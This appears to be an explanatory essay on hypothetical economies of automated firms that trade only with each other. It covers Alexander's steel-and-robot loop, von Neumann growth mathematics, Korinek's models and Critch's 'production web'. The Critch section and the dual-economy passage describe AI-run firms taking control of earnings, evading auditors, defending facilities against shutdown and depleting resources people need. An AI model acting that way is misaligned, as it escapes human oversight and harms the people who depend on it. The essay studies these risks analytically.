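# Self-sustaining economies of automated firms trading with each other

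## What it means for automated firms to sustain one another

An automated firm is a company in which AI systems and machines do almost all the management and other work, whoever owns it. A self-sustaining economy of automated firms is a hypothetical economy in which these firms trade with each other and could continue to do so without human workers, human customers or owners with any real say. The idea interests people who study the risks of AI because it describes how humanity might lose control of its economy through ordinary business decisions, without any AI system turning against anyone.

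Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, develops the idea from a single company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the profit for the sake of something else.

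A battery company could replace its inventor with a genetic algorithm (a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones), then replace its workers with robots. The money that used to pay the workers would go to the owners or to whoever sells and services the robots. The company would also lose the people who could have gone on strike or refused an order. Customers would notice no change, except perhaps a lower price.

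Then software replaces the chief executive. This changes little about where the company's money goes, since one salary is a small part of its spending, but no person inside the company now decides what it makes or whom it buys from. The shareholders can still vote the software out, if they can follow what it is doing. Next, they sell to a venture capital fund that an algorithm controls. People may well have put their savings into that fund, in which case the profits still reach them, but they choose only the fund, so no person makes decisions about batteries. Last, the company stops selling to the mother and instead makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials between other companies' sites.

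Alexander argues that an ordinary profit-seeking company could profitably make every one of the early replacements. He then supposes that the same thing has happened everywhere, with algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that dig mines, lay railways and build robots for one another. Such an economy would have all the usual signs of growth, but he calls it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

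### What ties firms to people

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of a kayak manufacturer, which still has what the battery maker lost. The manufacturer buys fibreglass, rubber and aluminium, pays for energy, and employs one person to deliver the finished kayaks. Its value added is its sales revenue minus the cost of the materials and energy it uses up. Part of that value added goes to the employee as pay, part goes to the local government as tax, and the manufacturer keeps the rest as profit.

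Pay reaches people directly, while profit can reach them through dividends and share prices, and tax through pensions and public services. BEA's *Charting the Economy* (2026) lists pay, government transfers (mainly Social Security) and income from assets (mainly dividends) as the leading contributors to the rise in US personal income in the first quarter of 2026, which was $224.5 billion at an annual rate. Households saved only 3.9 percent of their disposable income and spent most of the rest on consumption, which came back to firms as revenue.

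If a self-driving van replaces the delivery worker, the kayak company pays no wages and adds to people's incomes only through profit and tax. Alexander imagined governments and charities giving each citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and thought the result would be very good, at least for a while. But people would then depend heavily on ownership and taxation. An unhappy worker can hurt the company by stopping work, while a shareholder or pensioner has a legal claim, which is worth something only as long as somebody can make the company pay.

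Alexander reasoned that every chain of purchases ought to lead back to a person, because the earliest companies had to sell to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. He thought the same about shares, with people as the "stockholders of last resort", though he added "is this right?" in brackets. The argument is decent on how companies come into existence but weaker on what happens afterwards, since the battery maker began with a human customer and later stopped selling to her.

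### Trade between firms, and what GDP counts

Firms already sell an enormous amount to other firms. Economists separate intermediate inputs, which a firm uses up in making something else, from final demand, which covers purchases for consumption, investment, government or export. Gross output is roughly total sales and includes both. Gross domestic product (GDP) excludes intermediate sales because otherwise statisticians would count the fibreglass in a kayak twice, once when the kayak maker buys it and again when the kayak is sold.

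In the second quarter of 2026, US private industries produced output at an annual rate of $50.1 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry*. The St. Louis Fed's *Intermediate Inputs by Industry* puts the inputs they used at $21.0 trillion. So about 42 cents of every dollar of output was spent on inputs that firms bought at home or abroad, and the remaining $29.1 trillion was value added. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts GDP for all of 2025, including government, at $30.8 trillion, so private gross output is roughly one and a half times GDP. These figures still understate trade between firms, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis counts the output of retailers and wholesalers as only their sales minus the cost of the goods sold.

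None of this is a sign of trouble. A kayak maker that buys fibreglass from a company that buys resin from another company is just part of a supply chain, and a modern economy consists largely of supply chains. Looking at final demand instead would not isolate sales to people, because a "final" buyer need not be a person.

The problem is investment, which in GDP statistics means buying new capital goods such as equipment and buildings, as Lumen Learning's *Calculating GDP* explains, along with housing and additions to inventories. It doesn't include buying shares or bonds. Equipment counts if it lasts long enough. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines fixed assets as produced assets that firms use in production, repeatedly or continuously, for more than a year. A battery that goes into a new truck is an intermediate input, but the truck is final demand once a haulage company buys it,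 even if the company is fully automated and the truck will carry only ore.

Suppose an automated battery maker buys no inputs and sells $60 million of batteries to an automated truck maker. The truck maker uses them to build trucks, which it sells to an automated haulier for $100 million. Gross output is $160 million. Subtracting the $60 million of intermediate inputs leaves a contribution to GDP of $100 million, all of it investment, and consumption is zero. If output of batteries and trucks doubles the next year at the same prices, the firms' contribution to GDP doubles and consumption is still zero.

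A mild version of the divergence appeared in US data in early 2026. GDP grew at a 2.1 percent annual rate in the first quarter while consumer spending grew at only 0.5 percent, according to August figures in Wiseman's (2026) Associated Press report, *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*. (BEA later revised the GDP figure up to 2.5 percent.) BEA put investment first among the contributors to growth, with computing equipment and software prominent in it. It would be a mistake to read much into this. In the same August figures, the pattern reversed the next quarter, with consumer spending up 3.4 percent and GDP up 1.5 percent. Consumer spending is still about 70 percent of the US economy, according to Wiseman, whereas private investment was 17.5 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Shares of gross domestic product*. Companies also presumably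 buy servers today because they expect someone, eventually a person, to pay for what the servers do. But GDP does not measure that expectation, so the headline figure would be the same if the expectation disappeared and the buying continued.

### Three conditions

A self-sustaining loop is a group of firms whose outputs supply all the inputs the group needs to continue or grow. Scott Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots is a two-company example, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch's production web is a larger one. Whether humans have lost control of such a loop depends on three conditions that are easily confused.

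A group of firms has physical closure if it can make everything it uses, with no outside supply. This condition is demanding, since a group that makes 99 percent of what it uses is not closed if the other 1 percent includes a bearing the power station needs to run. People can still be fully in charge of a closed group. Suppose an island has automated mines, a power plant, a chip factory and robot workshops that together make every part they need. The owners built it to sell refrigerators, and the firms are instructed to produce only what households order. If people stop buying refrigerators, the island winds down, and if the owners would rather have washing machines, they can tell the firms to make those instead.

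A group of automated firms has demand closure when the firms' purchases from each other keep the group going without any human customer. Suppose automated chip, power and data-centre companies buy enough from one another to keep all of them busy, but the chip company needs a machine that only a human-staffed factory abroad can build, and pays for it from a large cash reserve. No household buys anything from the group, yet the group stops if the factory's workers stop shipping, and its owners can close it whenever they like. The group must cover its payments to outsiders with sales to outsiders, savings or new finance. Demand closure can therefore exist without physical closure, but probably not for very long unless somebody keeps lending.

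Loss of owner control means that the people who own the firms on paper can no longer redirect or stop them. It can occur without either of the other two conditions. Slate Star Codex describes a ride-hailing app that a programmer writes after a government bans Uber. The app takes payment in bitcoin, keeps a small cut, and offers part of that cut to anyone who lends it computing power, and perhaps sends the programmer a little profit. If the programmer kept no means of switching it off, the app would keep running even if the police arrested the programmer, although it would still depend completely on human drivers and paying human passengers.

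It helps to keep the conditions separate because each one that fails leaves people a way to intervene. If physical closure fails, people can withhold supplies. If demand closure fails, they can stop buying. If the owners still have control, the owners can order the firms to change course. The ride-hailing app would be a nuisance to regulators, but a boycott would put it out of business. People lose all these options only when all three conditions hold for the same group of firms, and even then a government might still be able to use force. An economy could also gradually come close to meeting all three conditions and stay there for decades.

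### What "no single system is misaligned" claims

AI agents would do much of the work inside an automated firm. These are AI systems that take actions, such as buying or negotiating, toward a goal over many steps. An agent has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it makes an honest mistake. It does not also have to serve humanity as a whole. If the battery maker tells its purchasing agent to secure cheap lithium, and the agent buys so much that a maker of hospital equipment has to go without, the agent is still intent-aligned.

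When people say that no single system in this scenario is misaligned, they mean that each AI system in the economy is trying to do what its own operator wants. That can be true even if the operators want bad things, or if none of them would have chosen the combined result.

It is hard to say who the operator is. The purchasing agent works for the battery company, whose manager is software that answers to a fund, which is also software and answers to some savers. Alexander worried that if a hundred layers like these separate a raw-materials company from any human, and each is slightly out of line with what the layer below it wants, the hundredth could be badly out of line, even if every system is trying its best. As a toy calculation, if each layer preserved 99 percent of what was wanted and the losses compounded, about 37 percent would remain after a hundred layers.

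Alexander's essay also describes a case outside this claim, in which a company takes the instruction to maximise shareholder value so literally that it kills many of its shareholders. The shareholders presumably wanted to live and spend the money, so this is a plain failure of intent alignment, of the sort AI safety researchers have long worried about. The stricter scenario has to work without any such failure.

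An economy of automated firms also differs from the best-known story about AI risk, in which one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else and takes over. It is a multipolar scenario, meaning a future in which many AI systems or organisations hold power and none dominates. Correcting or switching off the one system in time would prevent a takeover, but switching off one automated battery maker would mostly send its orders to a rival. Alexander thought the takeover was more likely. He expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone had time to build an economy around it, and thought his automated economy would need a world with human-level AI, fast growth and no sudden leap by a single system. If he is right about those conditions, evidence for such a leap is evidence against the automated economy.

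Automation might also simply make a few people very rich. Wages would collapse, profits would go to whoever owns the machines, and everybody else would depend on charity or the state. This could be terrible, and it could easily come before a self-sustaining economy of automated firms, but the factories would still be working for people. Even in the absurd economy Alexander pictured, so large relative to its customers that it ends up fetching them glacier water from Pluto, a person ordered the water. A government that wanted to spread the gains could tax the owners or hand out their shares, and the companies would do as the new shareholders told them. Under loss of owner control, the shares might still belong to the same few people or to every citizen, but no shareholder's instructions would affect what the companies did.

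## Scott Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, and the mathematics behind it

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander also gave a simpler example than the battery maker, with only two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other company's product if the price is low enough. He imagined the two settling into a stable loop and filling the universe with steel and robots "without caring whether anybody else wanted either". He admitted that the real economy is vastly more complicated and that he didn't know nearly enough to judge whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form a closed loop like this, but he guessed that one loop would be enough.

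Alexander's main objection was that nobody would have a reason to build the loop. He thought every chain of purchases and of shareholdings starts with people, and nobody wants a loop of steel and robots for its own sake. A rich enough person could finance one, but Alexander couldn't see why they would.

A loop might still form by accident, either through luck or through the drift Alexander feared across a hundred layers of companies. He thought some of today's economy already looked rather like this. People were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he wasn't sure whose needs that served.

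### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

Alexander could point to one real loop that arose by accident. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, on Amazon, which listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 shipping. The next day, the new copies cost nearly $2.8 million each.

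Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the pricing pattern by reloading the page. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by roughly 27 percent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach $23.7 million, bordeebook's peak on April 18. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook then cut its own to $134.97.

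Each rule made some sense. Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be very slightly the cheapest. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy and relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Neither seller had capped its price. Bordeebook's price stayed high even after the spiral ended. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that a week later bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another shop offered a better one for $197.67.

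This is decent evidence that two programs can each follow a sensible rule and together do something neither owner intended. It is very weak evidence for an accidental steel-and-robot loop, because only the listed price grew and the two sellers printed no books. A real loop would need ore and power, and entering a lower price wouldn't end it.

Eisen's arithmetic still applies to physical goods. He noted that a spiral needs only two factors whose product is greater than 1. *Universal Growth in Production Economies* (2018) contains a similar result for networks of producers who turn one another's goods into their own. If every cycle of trades multiplies goods by less than 1, the economy dies out however the producers divide the goods. Suppose a robot can produce 2 units of steel before it wears out, and a unit of steel makes 0.8 of a robot. Then one robot becomes 1.6 robots after a round trip.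 If a unit of steel made only 0.4 of a robot, the round trip would leave 0.8 of a robot, and the companies would shrink to nothing whatever prices they charged. The steel and robot companies would need better engineering to raise their factors, whereas the booksellers could change theirs by editing a line of code.

### Goods made from each other

A steel company also needs some steel, and a robot company needs some robots, so multiplying around a single cycle isn't quite enough. The mathematician John von Neumann solved the general problem in a paper he first presented at Princeton in 1932, which appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). He described an economy as a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others one period later. He asked which processes firms would use, how fast the economy could grow, and which prices and interest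 rate would go with that growth.

Here is a case with invented numbers.

| | To make 1 unit of steel | To make 1 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robots used up | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Making one unit of steel and one robot uses up 0.6 units of steel (0.1 + 0.5) and 0.6 robots (0.4 + 0.2). If the companies start with 100 of each, they can make 100/0.6, or about 166.7, of each. In the next period they can make 277.8 of each, and by the tenth period about 16,500.

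The table of inputs is a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 0.6. This means that making a certain mix of goods (here, equal amounts of each) uses up exactly 0.6 times that mix. The growth factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the eigenvalue were above 1, the companies would use up more than they made.

The trade between them balances too. From the first 100 of each, the steel company keeps 16.7 units of steel and needs 66.7 robots, while the robot company keeps 33.3 robots and needs 83.3 units of steel. They can swap the 83.3 units for the 66.7 robots, at 1.25 units of steel per robot. At that price each company spends 60 percent of its sales on inputs, so it earns 66.7 percent on what it spends, the same rate at which the loop grows. Von Neumann proved that the interest rate and the growth rate are always equal in his model, and that no faster growth is technically possible. He also pointed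 out that the growth factor could be below 1, because the available processes may be unproductive.

An unbalanced starting mix doesn't permanently slow growth. With 100 units of steel and only 50 robots, the companies can leave half the steel idle, make 83.3 of each good, and then grow at the same rate as if they had started with a balanced mix.

These models have no consumers. Von Neumann's version has workers, but he counted their necessities of life among the inputs and assumed that all income above those necessities goes back into production. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, trace this approach to economists such as David Ricardo, who considered wages as indispensable an input as raw materials or tools. Replacing a worker with a robot in such a model only changes an input from food to electricity. Kurz and Salvadori quote a critic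 who called von Neumann's paper "not very good economics", though they defend it as a theory of how an economy reproduces itself.

Alexander worries that the real economy is much more complicated than his loop. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* studies large economies with randomly chosen processes. The growth factor should rise with the number of technologies available and fall with the number of goods the economy has to produce. So needing more goods makes a loop harder to close, but having several ways to make each one makes it easier.

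### What people can take out

If people take a share *c* of everything the two companies make and the companies reinvest the rest, the growth factor becomes (1 − *c*)/0.6.

| Share people take | Growth per period | Units of each good people get in period 1 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 16.7 | 84.4 | 641 |
| 25% | 25% | 41.7 | 102 | 310 |
| 40% | 0% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
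| 50% | −16.7% | 83.3 | 40.2 | 16.2 |

People who take 10 percent of the loop's output each period get less at first than people who take 40 percent, but they get more from the fifth period on. If people take 50 percent, too little output is left to replace what the loop uses up, so the loop shrinks.

The economist Michio Morishima added consumption to von Neumann's model in 1960. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* explains that demand then comes from firms buying inputs, workers spending their wages, and owners spending part of their profits. The two companies pay no wages, and 40 percent of their output is profit. Owners who take 10 percent of output therefore spend a quarter of the profit, and growth falls by a quarter, from 66.7 to 50 percent.

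In this kind of model, a human customer who takes goods and gives nothing back slows growth. This is roughly the opposite of the everyday intuition that companies need customers to grow. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the companies always have a use for whatever people don't take.

### An input the loop cannot make

Von Neumann assumed that land, minerals and labour were available in unlimited quantities. Ricardo had already linked falling profits to the limited supply of fertile land. In an 1814 letter quoted by Kurz and Salvadori, he told Thomas Malthus that profits would never fall if every new investment came with new fertile land added to Britain.

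Advanced chips might be the equivalent for automated firms. Suppose each robot needs one chip, neither company can make chips, and an outside factory delivers 200 per period. In the first period the companies make 166.7 robots, so they have enough chips. In the second they have enough steel and robots to make 277.8, but only enough chips for 200, and robot production stays at 200 from then on. Making 200 of each good uses up only 120 of each, so every period the companies have 80 units of steel and 80 robots left over, which they can stockpile or use to pay for the chips. If the chip factory expands by 10 percent a period, the loop eventually grows at the same rate.

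Physical closure has failed here, so the owners of the chip factory now set the loop's pace and can charge it much of its surplus.

The companies could learn to make chips themselves. If each chip uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.2 robots, the three-good loop can grow at about 19 percent a period, and no outside supplier limits it. If each chip uses up 0.4 of each, growth is zero. If chips use more than that, the loop shrinks, even though it makes everything it uses. This could happen to a group of firms that rushed to replace its outside suppliers with less efficient ones of its own.

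Several economists expect computing hardware to be the limiting input once AI can do all the work. *We Won't be Missed* models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which expanding computing resources drive growth and labour's share of income falls to zero. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is less sure what will be scarce. In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, he mentioned energy and rare earths as candidates, and noted that firms can usually get around a bottleneck to some extent, for instance by developing technology that uses less energy. As a rule of thumb for how fast such an economy could grow, he asks how long robots and server farms together would take to double themselves. The steel and robot companies, with unlimited chips, would double in about 1.4 periods.

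### Machines as customers

Korinek had already been working on the question of consumers for some years. Textbook economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), he dropped the distinction. In his model, people and machines both supply labour and absorb resources that maintain them, improve them or increase their number. A person's groceries and a server's electricity serve the same purpose, and calling the spending consumption or investment makes no difference to the equations.

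He then added something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In a simplified version of his model, output is the square root of the product of land and machine labour, there is one unit of land, and each machine needs 0.1 units of output per period for upkeep. A hundred machines produce 10 units, which is just enough to maintain them. With fewer machines, there would be a surplus to build more, and with more machines, some would go without upkeep. If each machine does four times as much labour, the number settles at 400. With people in place of machines, this is Thomas Malthus's theory of population, in which numbers grow until everyone is at subsistence.

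Korinek describes the machine-only case of his model as a well-functioning economy in which machines produce solely for machines, and he explicitly rejects the "fallacy" that people are needed to provide demand. Unlike von Neumann's economy, it stops growing once it has filled the available land unless technology improves, though it continues to operate.

At the other end of the same model, people own the land and get everything above the machines' upkeep. Korinek suggests that the machines there can be seen as people's property, or equally as "emancipated but broke". Productive machines then support more people than could live without them. Control of the land, not the technology, determines which end occurs. That control can come from ownership or, as Korinek (2018) adds in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, from superior intelligence or brute force.

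In the most alarming long-run result, the value of human labour and the number of people both fall towards zero if machine productivity keeps rising. There are three exceptions. People survive if machines have no property rights and so never get more than upkeep, if machines have no use for anything in fixed supply that people need, or if human labour is essential for something machines can't do without. The first exception amounts to owners keeping control. The second looks unlikely to hold, because people and data centres both need energy and land. The third is a failure of physical closure.

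In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek tried to find machine absorption in the national accounts. For the second quarter of 2018, he counted US consumption, 68 percent of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18 percent, as machine absorption, with government spending shared between the two. He warned, correctly, that the machine figure was severely understated because most of what machines absorb counts as intermediate spending. But the figure also includes some human absorption, because investment covers new houses. The split is a useful way to look at the accounts but a poor measure of how far an economy serves machines.

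### An economy for people beside an economy for machines

Korinek's model has steady states at both ends but includes fairly little about how an economy would move between them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a possible path. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In its framework, output requires both physical capital and thinking. Once AI can do all of the thinking, physical capital such as robots and computing hardware becomes the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns it.

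Ordinarily people, though perhaps very few of them, would control the proceeds of AI services. But at some point AI systems may come to administer these proceeds themselves. Managers might hand over this authority because competitors have done so, or the systems might take it by force. The legal arrangement could be personhood, authority to sign for a parent company, or a human front man. If the AI systems respect human property, the result is a dual economy in which both people and AI systems accumulate capital.

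The authors expect the human share of this economy to vanish gradually. People's incomes could still rise, at least for a while. Suppose people start with 99 percent of the capital and theirs grows by 2 percent a year, while the AI systems' capital grows by 20 percent. After 30 years people own 43 percent of the total. After 60 years they own about 0.6 percent, although their capital has more than tripled. Inequality among people might even fall, since the human economy would look a bit like the present one. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's income distribution is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the gains.

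In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, a speaker gives a reason for the drift that doesn't depend on a difference in growth rates. People would go on paying each other for services, but they would also buy goods from the machine economy, which wouldn't buy human services, such as a barista's, in return. Wealth would therefore flow out of the human economy and not come back. People could cover this trade deficit with the returns on their assets, but if it exceeded those returns, they would have to sell the assets.

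The peaceful version depends on the AI systems respecting property, and Growiec and colleagues doubt that this would last on a finite planet. The two economies would compete for energy, land and minerals, and sufficiently capable AI could disregard human ownership and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. Korinek's result suggests that even full respect for property might not be enough, because people without land or capital can starve if machines outbid them for the energy needed to grow food.

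The dual economy should not be treated as a forecast. By design, the model leaves preferences and market structure unspecified. It also assumes that AI systems would control their own earnings, though whether they would is most of what one would want to know. If they do, and AI capital grows faster than everything else, it follows almost by arithmetic that the human share vanishes.

### Who buys the output?

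Many people find this hard to believe because they don't see who would buy the goods if machines did the work and nobody earned a wage. One version of the objection is that the whole point of production is consumption, and that when part of an economy has come to serve only itself, it has been a bubble and has burst. *The Autofac Era* accordingly predicts that, if AGI doesn't arrive within about five years, much of the economy will be automated but human consumers will still drive all of it. A reader named Graeme raised another version in the comments on Slate Star Codex. He thought software could replace managers and investors but not seven billion consumers, if only because there are so many of them.

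The objection became popular again in February 2026, when an essay from the research firm Citrini described a scenario in which white-collar wages collapse while the owners of computing power grow very rich. The essay called the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy (Fortune, 2026). A separate Fortune article (2026) objected that the argument assumes the lost wages vanish for good.

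Fortune makes the stronger argument here. Income that workers lose must show up as higher profits or lower prices. If the people or firms who receive it spend it, whether on yachts or robots, it becomes income for the sellers, but if they don't spend it, sales fall and the economy can shrink. The steel and robot companies have no demand problem only because each spends everything it earns on the other's products.

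A factory that makes refrigerators for households can't switch to making mining robots the moment its customers lose their jobs. It may well go bankrupt first, and so may its suppliers. An economy that starts out selling mostly to people could therefore stall before it can sell mostly to automated firms. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, takes the possibility of a shrinking economy seriously for this sort of reason. He proposes something like a sovereign wealth fund, which would keep demand up by giving people a stake in the growing share of income that goes to capital. This problem could disrupt the transition, but it doesn't show that an economy of automated firms would be unstable once established.

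A loop without consumers need not be a bubble. In a bubble, people pay a high price for something because they expect to sell it to someone else at a higher one. The robots in the worked example earn their price within a single period by making steel, so their buyers don't need to find someone who will pay more for them.

The bubble argument is much stronger against the steel company's shares than against its robots. Savers buy the shares because they hope to spend the proceeds one day. If they all become convinced that the company will reinvest forever and never pay them, the shares are worth nothing to them and the price collapses. The mines and robots are still there, so a company that funds its own expansion can carry on, but one that needs new money from savers every year cannot. The circular deals among today's AI companies are vulnerable to such a collapse to the extent that outside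 investors fund them.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers whether people's taste for human-made services would prevent explosive growth, and rates this very unlikely. One reason is that AI systems might own property and make purchases, in which case the measured size of the economy would reflect their preferences too. Another is that physical quantities could grow explosively even if GDP did not. Steel and robots are good examples, since they can be counted whether or not anybody wants them.

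### Starting a loop, and leaving it alone

The mathematics shows that firms can grow by supplying each other, without consumers, if they have productive enough technology and every input they need. It assumes that the first 100 robots exist and that nobody carries off the output. Von Neumann's theorem does not refute Alexander's objections, because they are about these two assumptions.

The first assumption seems easier to satisfy than Alexander thought. He asked why a rich person would finance a stable loop when there is no demand for one, but she might do it to get richer. Someone who starts with 100 units of steel and 100 robots and waits ten periods has about 16,500 of each. She intends to sell them and buy something nice, but in every period she can have 67 percent more by waiting one period longer. A fund manager (or a piece of software) instructed to maximise her long-run wealth will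 therefore keep advising her to wait. If she follows that advice, she ends up owning a loop that no human customer supports, even though she never wanted one and no accident occurred.

This is just saving as long as she can still cash in. The second assumption concerns control. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* treats an economy dominated by autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, in which society decides how much of the growing capital stock to take for human benefit each year and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version, they find that the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. Taking 4 of every 100 units from the steel and robot companies leaves 96, which become 160 a period later, so growth falls only from 67 to 60 percent. A modest harvest would therefore slow the loop very little and eventually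 be worth an enormous amount to people, provided a government can still collect it.

Alexander also considered people deliberately creating something nonhuman with its own basic preferences, such as an automated charity that funds mathematical research. He wasn't too worried about this, because if the charity held 0.1 percent of the money, 99.9 percent of the preferences guiding the economy would still be human.

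This treats the 0.1 percent as fixed. Suppose the charity's managers, or its software, decide to build up the endowment before spending any of it, while the people who own everything else consume 10 percent of output. Using the numbers from the worked example, the charity's capital grows by 67 percent a period and everyone else's by 50 percent. After 66 periods the charity owns half the economy. Korinek lists greater patience among the ways machines could accumulate resources within the ordinary rules of a market economy. People could keep their share by also consuming nothing, but then they would get no benefit from owning it.

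## Andrew Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a loop of companies that serves nobody could form without anyone setting out to build it, whereas Alexander couldn't see why anyone would build one. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which companies automate to keep up with their competitors and then trade more and more with each other. In every story, they become a "production web", a network of automated companies that needs nothing from outside, and humanity dies out.

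### From management software to extinction

The main story starts with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing tech companies turn it into "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly and even resolve some conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that don't use it begin to fall behind.

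The most automated companies also negotiate fastest. A small economy of trades develops among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. "Precision manufacturing" companies join them, with robots that can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers to start with. Together these companies can operate without input from anyone else. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers get very generous retirement packages.

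At this point people are doing well, because the web sells them plenty of goods very cheaply. But banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies and leave auditors without a useful paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Legal cases are hard to bring because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.

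By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs and its facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of their activity benefits people. Eventually they deplete or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

### What Critch argues for and what he assumes

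Critch says companies automate in the early stages because automation is profitable and companies that refuse it lose business. Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, and explain that automated companies would trade with each other in particular because companies that work quickly want partners who can close a deal quickly.

Firms gain more from automated suppliers when their own work is quick. Suppose a software company needs one day to do a job, and agreeing terms with a supplier takes one day if the supplier is automated and nine if it is run by humans. With the automated supplier, the company finishes a job every two days instead of every ten, so it completes five times as many. With the same negotiating times, a builder whose jobs take 90 days would finish one every 91 days instead of every 99, and so complete only about 9 percent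 more. The preference for automated partners should therefore be strong in software and finance but fairly weak in mining and construction, which the production web depends on.

Critch mostly assumes physical closure. The industries named in his story don't include chipmaking, so the precision manufacturers would have to make the chips too, and "almost anything" overstates what robots and 3D printers can make.

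The biggest gap in the story is the step from companies that serve people cheaply to companies that no longer need to serve them. In their version, Critch and Russell call this step an inflection point that the characters can hardly perceive, and they describe the rest as just one way things could go. The step combines three claims, which need separate support.

The companies in the production web could abandon people without losing anything they need, because a web that makes everything it uses has nothing to buy with its customers' money.

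The story also requires the companies to abandon people, which doesn't follow from their being able to sustain themselves by trading with each other. A company run for its shareholders would keep sending them goods or dividends even after it stopped needing customers. Critch therefore stipulates what the companies pursue. Loosely, each one maximises production in its sector, but its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that were tuned to produce good business results in the early days of the software. In the 2023 version, the objectives are a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the systems learned by imitating human business leaders. Neither version's objectives match what shareholders want. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two other AI safety researchers, replied that this sounds like ordinary misalignment of individual systems. On a plain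 reading they are right, and the story as told depends on a failure of intent alignment.

The last claim is that nobody could stop the companies. Critch says their facilities are "well-defended", but not why owners and governments would have let them become so. The 2023 version uses "secure" instead, which is easier to accept because ordinary factories are secured too. People's dependence on the companies better explains why they would be hard to stop, since shutting down whoever supplies your food would do you great harm. Critch and Russell compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The comparison is decent evidence that an industry can resist control while people still want its products, but much weaker evidence about companies that have stopped supplying people, because people would then have far less to lose by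 fighting them.

Critch partly argues for the resource depletion at the end of the story. If no company in the web loses anything when a river is poisoned, none has a commercial reason to prevent it. Korinek's model adds a mechanism that Critch leaves out, in which machines outbid people for farmland. Oxygen depletion is the hardest to believe, because there is so much oxygen.

### Four versions

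Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what.

| Version | What AI automates first | How the companies handle money | Why governments fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | They leave banks for digital currencies | Auditors have no useful records |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | Same as above | Same as above |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some banks automate and keep their business | Countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
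| Decentralised organisations | Deal-making | They use a new digital currency from the first day | The benefits arrive before anyone can organise against them |

In the engineering-first version, coding assistants replace programmers and sometimes chief technology officers. One of the web's companies later uses the coding assistants to develop a management assistant. This version differs mainly in the order of the two inventions.

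The version in which banks adapt is the most informative, because governments do roughly what a sensible reader would recommend. They require the companies and their banks to report what they spend, how it relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then adopt looser rules and boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose significance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The story is more plausible because this outcome doesn't require secret money. Many digital currencies publish every transaction, and some payment systems now being built for AI agents keep signed records of what a person authorised.

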